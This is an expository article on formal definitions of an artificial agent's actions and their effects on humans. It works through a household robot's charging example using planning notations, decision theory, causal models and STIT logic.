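# Formal definitions of an artificial agent's actions and their effects on humans

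## What is being defined, and the terms needed

A formal definition of action specifies which of an artificial agent's operations count as things it does in the world and what each of them changes. The agent may be a robot, a program that books hotel rooms or a classifier that sorts documents. Designers of planning software have long needed such a definition, since a program cannot search for a good sequence of steps without a description of what each step changes. Where people share the agent's surroundings, the definition also determines what the agent has done to them.

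Everyday language has no firm rule for when an artificial agent has done something to a person. A robot that drives into someone plainly has. It is less clear how to describe a robot that runs down a battery someone needs hours later, tells someone news that makes them change their plans, or computes a conclusion about someone and never passes it on.

Rules about AI depend on which changes count as an AI system's doing. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements for AI systems. The requirement on technical robustness and safety is meant to minimise and prevent harm, including unintentional harm. An engineer who wants to test a household robot against it must first decide which changes in the household are the robot's doing. In July 2020 the expert group added a checklist that developers and deployers can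 use to assess their own systems, but they must still make that decision themselves.

### The definition of 2021

Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) tried to supply the missing technical terms in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote the paper within AI4EU, an EU-funded project to build a European AI platform. They took their task from the guidelines, which call for translating requirements into procedures, or constraints on procedures, in the system's architecture.

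The label "human-centred AI" mostly refers to a way of designing. Ben Shneiderman's essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for devices that amplify people's abilities and leave them in control and responsible for the outcome. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes the approach as a design philosophy and a methodology. Serafini and colleagues, unusually, ask what parts a human-centred agent must have, and they name five: observations, requirements, actions, explanations and models. They define a model as any internal structure the agent uses to work out what is true now and predict what will be true later.

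The definitions rest on the *agent–environment pair*, written (Ag, Env), which separates what is internal to the agent from everything outside it. Each half is in exactly one state at any time t, written State(Ag)_t and State(Env)_t, so the pair can be described as two parallel sequences of states. Much of this comes from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) recounts, defines an agent as anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act in it through effectors. Serafini and colleagues stress that humans belong to Env, so a change in what a person knows is a change in the environment, just as moving a chair is.

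The agent has direct access to its own state but not to the environment's. It has only observations, among which Serafini and colleagues count people's requests and commands, and their first definition describes how these arise:

Obs_t ~ Pr( · | State(Env)_t, State(Ag)_t )

The vertical bar means "given", so the *conditional probability* Pr(x | y) is the probability of x among the cases in which y holds. In the formula, then, the agent's observation at time t follows a probability distribution, possibly an unknown one, that depends on the states of the environment and the agent at that moment. For example, a clean light sensor and a dusty one can give different readings of the same grey sky.

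In Definition 2, an agent has a set of actions A, and every action a in A has a set of effects, Eff(a). These effects are changes in the environment's state that must be "directly relevant for the humans" who live or work there. The mapping Eff from actions to effects may be deterministic, with one outcome for each action; non-deterministic, with several possible outcomes but no probabilities; or probabilistic.

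The definition and the discussion around it contain three claims. One is that there are two kinds of action. *Physical actions* change the state of the environment, as when a robot moves forward ten centimetres or a car brakes. The term is used loosely, since the examples also include a software assistant booking a room or buying a hundred shares. *Informative actions* give a human information, as when a program reports that the price of those shares is falling.

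The next claim is that internal decisions are not actions, because they alter only the agent's own state. A program that sorts a document into a class has not yet acted; it acts when it communicates the result to the person who wanted it. Serafini and colleagues back this with a test. Unless execution fails, the state of the environment or of the humans in it should differ after an action from what it was before. They also keep out of A whatever the humans do and whatever happens in the environment on its own. (An earlier passage of the paper, which describes the overall schema, uses "actions" more widely and includes what people do to the agent. Definition 2 is the narrower and more useful of the two.)

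The remaining claim is that the effects must be relevant to humans. The paper gives no formal criterion for relevance, which it calls a "pre-theoretical notion".

Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has a modest scope. They consider a single agent, so the definition does not cover two robots that each take a harmless amount from a battery and together empty it. They also consider only collaborative settings, which excludes agents that compete with people, such as a program that bargains against a customer. They call their account "certainly preliminary", and the repository Zenodo lists the paper, *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021), as a preprint. Eff(a) describes changes, but Definition 2 has no scale for whether a change is better or worse for the person it affects, a gap they do not list.

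The more recent *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) also includes consequences for people in its definition, but it reserves the term "agent behavior" for actions that unfold over time and adapt to feedback. It excludes a single reply to a single query unless the reply is part of a longer task, an interaction or a high-stakes setting, whereas one communicated classification is enough to meet Serafini and colleagues' definition.

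*ComBodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the person's changing state the main thing to be modelled, whereas in the 2021 paper it is one unstructured part of Env. Its example is an older adult who has missed a dose of medicine. A software agent can send another reminder and a robot can fetch the pills, but neither action reveals whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided to refuse. The older definition is easier to analyse, and a small example is enough to show most of what follows from it.

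### A robot, a battery and a dinner

Serafini and colleagues give the example of a domestic robot that plugs itself into its charging station. This may not affect anybody directly, but if the charge comes from the home's solar-powered battery, the inhabitant may be unable to cook dinner later. Their example includes no numbers, so the ones below are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

At midday the robot either charges from the home battery or waits. It also either warns the inhabitant that power may run short in the evening or stays silent. The afternoon sky is sunny with probability 0.5, mixed with probability 0.3 or dull with probability 0.2, regardless of what the robot does. If the sky is sunny, the battery holds enough power for dinner whatever the robot did. If it is mixed, the battery holds enough only if the robot waited. If it is dull, the battery never holds enough.

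An unwarned inhabitant cooks in the evening, and a warned one cooks early, which is always possible. Dinner cooked in the evening is worth 1 to the inhabitant, dinner cooked early is worth 0.8 because the hour is inconvenient, and going without dinner is worth 0.

Charging and warning are both actions under the 2021 definition, because charging draws power out of the battery and warning changes what a person knows. Waiting and staying silent change nothing by themselves. The example includes them as alternatives to compare with the two actions.

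The numbers 1, 0.8 and 0 are *utilities*, that is, numbers stating how good an outcome is for a given person. They belong to the inhabitant; the robot's own state of charge has no value here. Since nobody knows at midday what the sky will do, a comparison of the robot's options needs an average. The *expected utility* of an act, as Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. For waiting in silence this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The other three options work the same way:

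| The robot's course | Sunny (0.5) | Mixed (0.3) | Dull (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, stay silent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Charge, stay silent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Charge, warn | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait, warn | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Silent charging leaves the inhabitant 0.3 worse off on average than silent waiting. The whole loss comes from the mixed afternoons, the only ones on which the robot's choice decides whether the battery suffices. Adding a warning to charging makes up the loss exactly. If the robot has waited, the same warning has an average value of zero. It leaves the inhabitant 0.2 worse off on the sunny and mixed afternoons, which have a combined probability of 0.8, and 0.8 better off on the dull ones, which have a probability of 0.2, so the expected loss and gain are both 0.16 and cancel. The value of the informative action therefore depends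 on the physical action that goes with it.

Three of the four options tie at 0.8. The two with a warning give 0.8 for certain, while silent waiting gives a full dinner on four afternoons out of five and none on the fifth. Expected utility ignores this difference because it averages the outcomes and leaves out their spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and lists risk-aversion among four major challenges to it. An inhabitant who hates going hungry more than the average reflects could reasonably prefer the warning.

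### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

The table takes for granted that the robot's charging brings about the shortage on a mixed afternoon. To state such a claim exactly, researchers use a *structural causal model*: a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) separates the exogenous variables, whose values come from factors outside the model, from the endogenous ones, whose values the model's equations determine, and allows agents to intervene only on the latter. In the household the sky is exogenous, and the robot cannot touch it. The rest is endogenous:

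- A (the robot's course) := charge or wait, as the robot's program determines
- W (the message) := warn or silent, likewise
- C (cooking time) := early if W = warn, otherwise evening
- B (battery in the evening) := enough if the sky is sunny, or if it is mixed and A = wait; otherwise too little
- D (dinner) := early if C = early; evening if C = evening and B = enough; otherwise none

A now names a variable whose value is the course of action taken, whereas in Definition 2 it named the whole set of actions. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) stresses that the sign := marks a direction, from causes to what they determine, which an ordinary equals sign does not show. For example, the sky and the robot determine the battery's state, but bringing in a spare battery would not affect the sky.

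An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a, regardless of A's usual causes. In the model, this means replacing A's equation with the constant a and leaving all the other equations unchanged. The notation is needed because Pr(B | do(A = a)) can differ, sometimes greatly, from the ordinary conditional probability Pr(B | A = a).

Suppose the robot has a reliable forecast and a program that lets it charge only before sunny afternoons. A diary of the house would show that the battery was sufficient every time the robot charged, so Pr(B = enough | A = charge) = 1. On the days it waited, the sky was mixed or dull, and the battery was sufficient on 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 of them. Charging therefore appears better for dinner than waiting. But if someone overrides the program and makes the robot charge every day, the battery is sufficient only when the sky is sunny, with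 probability 0.5. If they make it wait every day, the probability is 0.8. The ranking reverses because the sky affected both the charging and the battery in the diary, while do(A = charge) removes the sky's effect on charging.

The original example has no such program, and the robot's choice there is independent of the sky. Conditional and interventional probabilities therefore agree, and the table needs no correction. A real robot charges or waits for reasons that may depend on the sky, so independence can't be assumed.

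An intervention concerns what would happen in a case about which nothing is yet known, while a *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in a particular case that has already occurred, had the action been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives its plain form as a conditional such as "if event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a counterfactual query as observed evidence combined with a hypothetical intervention made in retrospect. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the three steps of the calculation: abduction, action and prediction.

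Say the robot charged, said nothing, and the inhabitant went without dinner. Would there have been a dinner if the robot had waited?

- Abduction: use the evidence to update what is known about the exogenous variables. The sky cannot have been sunny, since the battery would then have sufficed. It was mixed with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, or dull with probability 0.4.
- Action: replace the equation for A with A := wait.
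- Prediction: run the altered model with the updated probabilities. Dinner takes place if the sky was mixed, so the answer is 0.6.

This differs from the 0.8 for waiting in general, because the failed dinner is evidence about the weather. The real and imagined afternoons have the same weather and differ only in the robot's course and its consequences. This shared background also makes counterfactuals hard to answer. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* points out that they generally cannot be answered without a fully specified model, including every function and the distribution of every exogenous variable. The household example has such a model by stipulation, but in an actual home somebody would have to find it out.

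A counterfactual also does not settle by itself what caused what. According to the Stanford entry, forty years of discussion have cast doubt on every simple counterfactual analysis of individual causes. The household example gives one modest reason for care. If the inhabitant looked out of the window and knows that the sky was dull, the 0.6 drops to 0. In that case, waiting would not have saved the dinner, even though the robot charged and the battery ran short.

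## How formal models represent actions and effects

To work out how waiting would have affected the dinner, we first need a description of what waiting and charging do. Serafini and colleagues require each action to have a set of effects, but they prescribe no notation for it. Planning, decision theory and causal modelling offer several notations, and a fact about the robot's charging that takes one line in one of them may be impossible to express in another.

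In the household example, the *reserve* is the energy in the home battery at midday. Charging uses it up, and waiting preserves it. On a mixed afternoon, the battery has enough energy for dinner only if the reserve is still there.

### Charging as a list of changes

The plainest notation comes from STRIPS, a problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, first described in a technical note. As Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, explain, the program starts from a world model, which is a collection of logical formulas, and looks for a sequence of operators that turns it into a model in which a goal formula is provable. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the action; an add list of facts that become true; and a delete list of facts that stop being true. The robot's charging looks like this:

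- Preconditions: the robot is at its station; the reserve is in the home battery
- Add: the robot is charged
- Delete: the reserve is in the home battery

Facts on neither list stay unchanged. The operator has one outcome, so it can express only a deterministic Eff(a). It also describes effects only as far as the battery. Dinner is hours away and depends on the sky, which the operator cannot represent.

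McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had taken a more general route, the *situation calculus*. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write one out in full, so a program stores only some facts about it. A *fluent* is a function whose value depends on the situation: Reserve(s) is true if the home battery holds its reserve in situation s. The function result(p, σ, s) gives the situation that follows when p carries out the action σ, starting in s. With only one agent in the house the p can go, and the effect of charging becomes

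¬Reserve(result(charge, s))

where ¬ means "not". Whatever situation the robot charges in, the next one has no reserve.

Since result is a function, an action again has one outcome. McCarthy and Hayes also assumed that the laws of motion determine all later situations from a given one. The program can still be uncertain because it lacks facts. For example, if it has no information about the sky, it cannot derive whether the battery will suffice. McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching probabilities to sentences and agreed that the formalism would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence, partly because people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign them.

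### Three ways for the description to go wrong

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the *frame problem* when they tried to prove that a person could get into conversation with someone by looking up their number in the telephone book and dialing it. The proof failed because the premises did not imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They had to add both facts by hand. They noted that with n actions and m fluents, a programmer might have to write mn such conditions. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in lecture slides on knowledge representation, put the number at about twice that. By that estimate, a domestic robot with 50 actions and 200 fluents would need about 20,000 statements, most of them as obvious as "charging does not open the window".

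STRIPS escapes this with its rule that unlisted facts stay put. In the situation calculus the best-known remedy is the *successor state axiom*, which Raymond Reiter proposed in 1991. The programmer writes one axiom for each fluent, covering everything that can make it true or false:

Reserve(result(a, s)) ↔ a = refill ∨ (Reserve(s) ∧ a ≠ charge)

The reserve is there after action a exactly when either a refilled it, or it was there before and a was not charging. (The refilling, say from the grid, is an invented addition to the example.) Now 200 axioms replace 20,000. Many authors write do(a, s) where McCarthy and Hayes write result, and this notation is unrelated to the intervention do(A = a) in causal models.

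Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational side of the frame problem, which successor state axioms solve by reducing what has to be written, from an inferential side, which they leave open. To determine whether a window is still open after ten actions, a program has to apply the window's axiom ten times, and do the same for every other fact it needs.

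In 1987, Andrew Haas proposed a different approach, which Schubert describes in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*. The programmer specifies which action a given change requires. For example, if a robot held an object before an action and no longer holds it afterwards, the action was putting it down. In the household example, the rule would be that if the battery's reserve is gone, the robot charged. This form is convenient for working out who drained a flat battery. However, Haas proposed it for a world in which actions happen one at a time, and the inference is invalid if the inhabitant can also drain the battery by running the washing machine while the robot waits.

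The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. Suppose a modeler thinks of charging as something that happens to the robot, and so puts "the robot is charged" on the charging operator's add list and leaves the delete list empty. By the rule for unlisted facts, the reserve is then still in the home battery after charging, and a planner will schedule charging at noon and cooking at eight on a mixed afternoon. The rule solves the frame problem but makes omissions worse, because the formalism implies that an overlooked effect does not occur instead of leaving the question open.

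One can instead try to derive indirect effects from general laws. The same energy cannot be in two places, so a law might be "never both a robot charged from the home battery and a full reserve". This could mean that charging removes the reserve, or that charging is impossible until the reserve has gone. A person can see which reading is right, but the formula doesn't specify it, so the programmer has to add a direction from cause to effect. For a planner, this ambiguity is one of many sources of bad plans. It is more serious for a definition built around effects on humans, because those effects tend to come at the end of the causal chain. Serafini and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that relevance may emerge through complex causal chains.

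The *qualification problem* concerns an action's preconditions. McCarthy and Hayes list several things that could prevent the telephone call from succeeding: someone has torn out the page, the caller is blind, the company has printed the wrong number, or the phone system is down. A programmer can add a condition to rule out each one, but "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". They proposed an operator, *normally*, that would let a program conclude that the call will probably succeed unless its stored facts include a breakdown. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

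Charging can fail for endless reasons, such as a blown fuse, a bent plug or a socket that someone switched off. The 2021 definition covers them all with one condition, requiring a change of state only when execution does not fail. This avoids listing every possible failure, but it leaves failure undefined, and failed actions have effects too. A robot that misses its charging station and stops against the kitchen door has not charged, but it may still have prevented someone from making dinner.

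### Representing the sky

A *Markov decision process*, the model behind most work on reinforcement learning, has room for chance. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition probability T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends on the present state and the action, and on nothing earlier. If m is the household at midday, the robot's two physical options are

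T(enough | m, charge) = 0.5  T(too little | m, charge) = 0.5

T(enough | m, wait) = 0.8  T(too little | m, wait) = 0.2

If the modeller lets m include the afternoon's weather, all these probabilities become 0 or 1 and charging is deterministic again. Whether Eff(a) is deterministic or probabilistic therefore depends partly on what the description includes.

The numbers usually come from records of past behaviour, which can mislead, as the diary of the forecast-following robot showed. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives the conditions under which they do not. The estimate must use the whole state as well as the action, and no hidden factor may influence both what the agent does and what follows. In the diary, the sky is such a factor if it is missing from m.

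Even correct transition probabilities do not determine how often charging deprives the inhabitant of the dinner, because they give separate distributions for charging and waiting without specifying how the two outcomes are related on the same afternoon. The battery suffices with probability 0.8 after waiting and 0.5 after charging, so the share of afternoons on which it would have sufficed after either action is between 0.3 and 0.5. The share on which only waiting would have sufficed is 0.8 minus that, so T is compatible with any value from 0.3 to 0.5. The counterfactual probability for the failed dinner, which was 0.6 in the full causal model, could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

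Leonard Savage's theory of decision, published in 1954, removes this slack. A Savage *act* is a function from states of the world to consequences. With a silent robot:

- charge: sunny ↦ dinner, mixed ↦ no dinner, dull ↦ no dinner
- wait: sunny ↦ dinner, mixed ↦ dinner, dull ↦ no dinner

Serafini and colleagues use "state" to mean the condition of the environment at a given time, which actions alter. Savage uses it to mean a way the world might be, which the choice of act does not influence. In the household example, the state in Savage's sense is the sky. Both acts are defined for the same three skies, so their effects can be compared under each one. The effects differ only when the sky is mixed, so the share of cases in which they differ is exactly 0.3. An act's effect is probabilistic if the model gives the probabilities of the skies, and non-deterministic if it does not.

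Savage treats two operations with the same consequences in every state of the sky as the same act, so a robot that drains the reserve by boiling kettles all afternoon has performed the same act as the charging robot. Definition 2 distinguishes a from Eff(a) and can count these as two actions. Savage also counts every function from states to consequences as an act, including "dinner if and only if the sky is dull", which no robot could carry out, and his theory requires the decision maker to have preferences about these acts too. Savage's acts also contain no mechanism, so they leave out the battery, which connects the charging to the missing dinner.

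A structural causal model again includes the battery as a variable. The sky is exogenous and plays the role of Savage's states, while the equations describe how the robot's course of action A affects the dinner D through the battery B. The effect of do(A = charge) on dinner can be calculated from these equations, so a modeler who has written the battery's equation correctly need not specify that effect separately. A modeler who leaves A out of the battery's equation repeats the mistake made in the faulty operator.

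Interventions also address a problem that McCarthy and Hayes raised about their own *result* function. Someone asked how he would feel tonight if he challenged a man to a duel tomorrow may reply that it depends on how he came to do it, such as whether he had been drugged or the words had simply popped out. They concluded that the result of an action that will not occur is defined only in certain representations of the world, and they called this a blemish. The do-operator makes the representation explicit by stipulating that the value of A is set from outside the model and that everything that does not depend on A stays the same.

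### Causal influence diagrams

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) add marks to a causal graph to distinguish the agent's choices from other variables, which a plain causal graph does not do. The result is a causal influence diagram, in which some nodes are decisions, some are utilities and the rest are chance nodes. The arrows into a decision node show what information the agent has when it decides. The modeller supplies a conditional probability distribution for every node except the decisions. A policy π specifies the probability of each decision given that information, and its value is the expected sum of the utility nodes.

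The household's diagram has the arrows of its causal model, with the robot's course and message as decisions and a utility node that depends on the dinner. Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to find *observation incentives*. An agent has one for a variable if the best policy that can use the variable has strictly higher expected utility than the best policy that can't. If the robot's four options are treated as a single decision, with an arrow from the sky to it, a perfect forecast lets the robot wait silently on sunny and mixed afternoons and warn on dull ones, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Without the forecast it can reach 0.8 at best, so the robot has an observation incentive for the sky, and the forecast adds 0.16 to its expected utility.

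That calculation assumes a robot built to maximise the inhabitant's utility. The utility nodes of a causal influence diagram represent the agent's objective, whatever that is. If the designer rewards the robot for its own state of charge, the utility node depends on the robot's battery, and dinner becomes an ordinary chance node with no path to the utility node. The robot's best policy is then to charge every day, and a forecast would not change what it does. The arrows from charging to the missing dinner are the same in both diagrams, so a reader can trace the agent's effect on the inhabitant without knowing its objective.

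These diagrams have no direct counterpart to the preconditions in STRIPS. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adds one by letting variables upstream of a decision restrict the available options. In its worked example, a consumer cannot spend more than the money in the bank plus this period's income. A robot that can't charge from an empty battery fits the same pattern. The paper's models also allow input variables with no probability distribution. If the sky is such an input in a household model, Eff(a) is non-deterministic.

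In their basic forms the notations compare as follows:

| Notation | Deterministic Eff(a) | Non-deterministic Eff(a) | Probabilistic Eff(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS operator | yes | no | no |
| Situation calculus with successor state axioms | yes | only through missing facts, such as the sky | no |
| Markov decision process | yes, with probabilities of 0 and 1 | no | yes |
| Savage act | yes, if the state of the world is known | yes, with no probabilities on the states | yes, with probabilities on the states |
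| Structural causal model | yes, if the exogenous values are known | yes, with no distribution on the exogenous variables | yes |

### Must an action change anything?

In three of the notations, doing nothing counts as an action. A Markov decision process can have a "wait" action, Savage's acts include doing nothing, and in the causal model it is a value of A. Serafini and colleagues are stricter, since they require a successful action to change the state.

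Taken literally, this condition excludes very little, because the world changes anyway. On a sunny afternoon the home battery is fuller at four o'clock than at noon, so the environment of a robot that waited in between has changed. The condition presumably covers only changes that the action itself produces. That reading excludes waiting, as intended, but it also excludes things that look very much like actions. A robot that holds a ladder steady while someone changes a bulb succeeds when the ladder stays where it was. A heating controller that keeps a room at 20 degrees through a frosty night leaves the temperature unchanged.

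Omissions are harder still to handle. If the robot charges, a warning raises the inhabitant's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so a difference of 0.3 depends on whether the robot gives one. Under Definition 2, silence is not an action and has no Eff, so anyone who adds up the effects of the robot's actions will attribute the whole loss to charging. If the robot has to charge at noon because someone depends on it to get out of bed, this places the fault on the only part of its behavior that was unavoidable.

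Counting every omission would be no better, because the refrigerator and the neighbour's lawnmower also gave no warning. A causal model handles this through its variables. The robot has a variable W with the values warn and silent, while the lawnmower has no such variable because it cannot speak. This is reasonable, but it means that the modeller has decided in advance which failures to warn matter.

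Ladder, heating and silence have a common feature. In each case the state may be just what it was before, and yet it differs from what it would have been if the agent had done something else. Philosophers and logicians have built this comparison into the "seeing to it that" or STIT logics, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in the late 1980s. At a given moment several *histories*, that is, complete courses of events, are still possible. Each choice open to the agent rules some of them out. In the version known as deliberative STIT, an agent sees to it that Q if two conditions hold:

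- Q is true in every history that the agent's choice leaves open.
- Q is false in at least one history that was possible at that moment, so the outcome was not guaranteed anyway.

The definition does not refer to the state beforehand. A robot that waits sees to it that the reserve is still there at one o'clock, since waiting guarantees this and charging would have prevented it. The robot at the ladder sees to it that the ladder stands if its grip is good enough to guarantee that. No robot sees to it that the sun sets, because the sun would set whatever the robot did, so the second condition fails. An agent omits, or refrains from, something when it sees to it that it does not see to that thing. The second condition then requires that the agent could have done the thing, so the lawnmower, which could not have, does not count as refraining.

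But the first condition is very hard to meet when the outcome also depends on the weather. Silent charging does not guarantee a missed dinner, because the afternoon may be sunny, and neither do the robot's other three options. So the robot never sees to it that the inhabitant goes hungry, even though silent charging means 0.3 fewer dinners on average. It can still earn credit for a dinner. A warned inhabitant in this example always cooks early, so by warning, the robot sees to it that there is a dinner, which there would not have been if it had stayed silent on a dull day. This asymmetry disappears if the sky has already turned out mixed when the robot chooses. Only mixed histories are then possible, so silent charging guarantees the missed dinner, and waiting would have avoided it. A robot without a forecast could not tell these two cases apart, although silent charging deprives the inhabitant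 of a dinner only in the second.

Neither test is adequate alone, because comparing before with after misses the ladder case and requiring a guarantee misses most effects that involve chance. Comparing probabilities under alternative courses of action handles both, but it requires choosing which alternative to compare with, and that choice is disputed.

### When is a real act an intervention?

All these comparisons in a causal model use do(A = a), which sets A to a and affects other variables only through A. A real action can change several variables directly. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, ask what makes an action an intervention on only one variable. The usual answer is that it affects only that variable and those downstream of it. But checking this requires knowing which variables are downstream, and interventions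 were supposed to provide that causal knowledge.

One of their examples, about a household's hourly electricity use, closely resembles the robot's case. Suppose someone reduces consumption at noon by persuading a resident not to start the dishwasher. Whether consumption changes later in the day depends on whether the resident washes up by hand or starts the machine at six. "Reduce consumption at noon" can therefore mean two different acts with different effects. "Wait" is ambiguous in the same way. In the household model, it means that the robot leaves the home battery alone until after dinner. A robot that puts off its charging until just before the oven goes on has also waited at noon, but the 0.8 does not apply to it.

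Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose the reverse order: start with a set of *elementary actions*, the simple things that somebody outside the system can do to it, and use them to define causal direction. X causes Y, relative to that set, if the set contains only two kinds of action: those that change the distribution of X but preserve Pr(Y | X), and those that preserve the distribution of X but change Pr(Y | X). Their clearest case is a track on which a child places a ball at some height X, and light barriers measure its speed Y further down. Having an older child place the ball higher preserves the relation between height and speed, while moving the barriers changes that relation but not the heights, so height causes speed. The reverse direction doesn't fit the definition, because changing the speeds while preserving Pr(X | Y) would take two changes carefully tuned to each other.

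The definition can give surprising results. Suppose the owner of two bank accounts can pay money into or out of the current account and can move money between it and the savings account. A transfer changes both balances and preserves their sum, while a payment changes only the current balance, so under the definition the savings balance causes the current balance. The two batteries in the household have the same structure. Charging the robot moves energy from the home battery to the robot's, and cooking drains only the home battery, so the robot's charge causes the home battery's level. If the robot can also vacuum the floor, which drains only its own battery, neither battery's level meets the definition of a cause of the other.

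Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that which actions count as elementary is debatable, and that many everyday causal claims are borderline. Their account avoids circularity by making that decision part of listing the actions. Definition 2 likewise specifies the set A first, then attaches effects to its members. If Janzing and Garrido Mejia are right, choosing A already settles part of what causes what, and two engineers who list different actions for the same robot could disagree about its effects without either being mistaken.

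### A test with learned models

An engineer may hope to let a robot learn the effects of its actions from experience instead of specifying them formally. Madapathi's October 2026 study examines whether it helps to build the causal treatment of actions into a learned *forward model*, a program that predicts what state an action will lead to. The study has a single author, and its environments are all synthetic, consisting of seven random causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20.

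Madapathi's causal model has one small neural network for each variable and learns which variables depend on which. An action overwrites the variable it targets. The three comparison models are neural networks that take the action as an additional input. A planner uses each model to simulate six candidate actions over three steps, discards those it predicts are unsafe, and declines to act if none remain. Declining is the right response in a quarter of the trials. The score for safety violations runs from 0, for a planner that simulates the true system without noise, to 1, for a planner that predicts no change.

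When built from the observed variables, the causal model recovered the true graph in all 15 runs on the smaller systems, and its three-step predictions had a lower error in all 396 paired comparisons. The gain in safety was less clear. On 10-variable graphs, the causal model scored 0.25 against 0.31 for the best rival, but it was safer in only 8 of 15 pairs, which Madapathi describes as within the noise. The gap was wider for actions on two variables at once, which were not in any model's training data (0.18 against 0.28), and on 20-variable graphs (0.41 against 0.53), though there were only two such graphs. Giving the causal model the true graph hardly helped on the smaller systems, so the remaining errors must come chiefly from learning the mechanisms from noisy data.

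Madapathi withdraws an earlier version's claim that the causal model committed 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In every run, the earlier causal model learned a graph with no arrows, and the task mainly tested whether a model could handle action values outside its training range. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The new results also deserve some caution because the test systems belong to the same mathematical family as the causal model, which is the most favourable setting for it.

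Madapathi also trained a version that compresses its observations into learned *latent* factors and applies interventions to those. It did worse than every rival, with scores of 0.68 and 0.90 on the smaller and larger graphs, and this is probably the most useful finding. An action on the third observed variable overwrote the third latent factor, although nothing in the training had made the two correspond. It is as if the robot had learned a factor that mixes the reserve with the weather, and then changed both to simulate charging.

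## Why internal decisions are excluded

Before an engineer can attach effects to a robot's actions, someone has to list the actions. Between eleven o'clock and noon the household robot checks its own charge, simulates the afternoon, compares its four options, settles on one and plugs itself in. The 2021 definition puts only the plugging in on the list. Serafini and colleagues argue as follows:

- An action changes the state of the environment or of the humans in it, unless its execution fails.
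- Taking a decision changes only the agent's own state.
- Taking a decision is therefore not an action. The action is the execution of what the agent decided.

By the paper's definition, actions change something outside the agent, so a critic can only argue that another definition would be more useful. The paper also says that decisions change nothing outside the agent, but this is a claim about machines and may be false of a particular one. It assumes, as the paper does earlier, that every interaction between agent and environment passes through sensors and effectors.

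The test case of the document-sorting program also applies to the household. If the robot classifies one of the inhabitant's letters as an urgent bill but tells nobody, the bill stays unpaid. The robot would perform an informative action only if it announced the result.

Serafini and colleagues do not always follow this rule. Just after their definition, they give an agent's decision to grant a mortgage as a clear case of relevance to a person. Under their rule, the relevant action is telling the applicant or paying out the money. The slip is easy to make, and European courts have also treated some credit scores as decisions.

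### What the exclusion buys

Outsiders can observe an agent's actions if the definition of an action excludes internal decisions. With a meter on the home battery and a record of the robot's messages, an inspector can list what the robot did to the household without examining its memory. This is a large advantage if a neural network controls the robot, because nobody can easily identify a decision from the network's parameters.

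The exclusion also prevents double counting. Silent charging lowers the inhabitant's expected utility by 0.3 compared with silent waiting. If deciding to charge were a separate action with the same effect, the robot's actions would add up to a loss of 0.6. If someone had switched off the socket, the robot would have decided to charge and failed, and the total would still be a loss of 0.3 even though the reserve was untouched.

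Finally, excluding internal decisions separates requirements on behaviour from requirements on how the agent reaches a decision. Serafini and colleagues define a formal requirement as an expression that unambiguously describes when an agent–environment pair fulfils it, and they say that this definition focuses on behaviour. It does not cover demands that an agent's training data be unbiased or comply with data protection law. If one robot warns the inhabitant because it has studied the clouds and another warns every Tuesday, they behave identically on a cloudy Tuesday, and only a requirement on how they decide can distinguish them.

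Decisions still have a role elsewhere in the 2021 paper. It defines an explanation as a representation of the reason why the agent decided to execute an action. The agent must also be able to detect that a person wants to interrupt an action it has only planned. The person must first learn of the plan, which requires an earlier informative action.

### Computations as actions

Research on *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about what to reason about, does count internal decisions as actions. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it around 1990 for programs that play games. In the abstract of a 1989 paper, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, they treat search steps as decisions "in the same sense as actions in the world". Like choosing a move, choosing a search step has consequences, because examining one line of play leaves less time for the others and can change which move the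 program makes.

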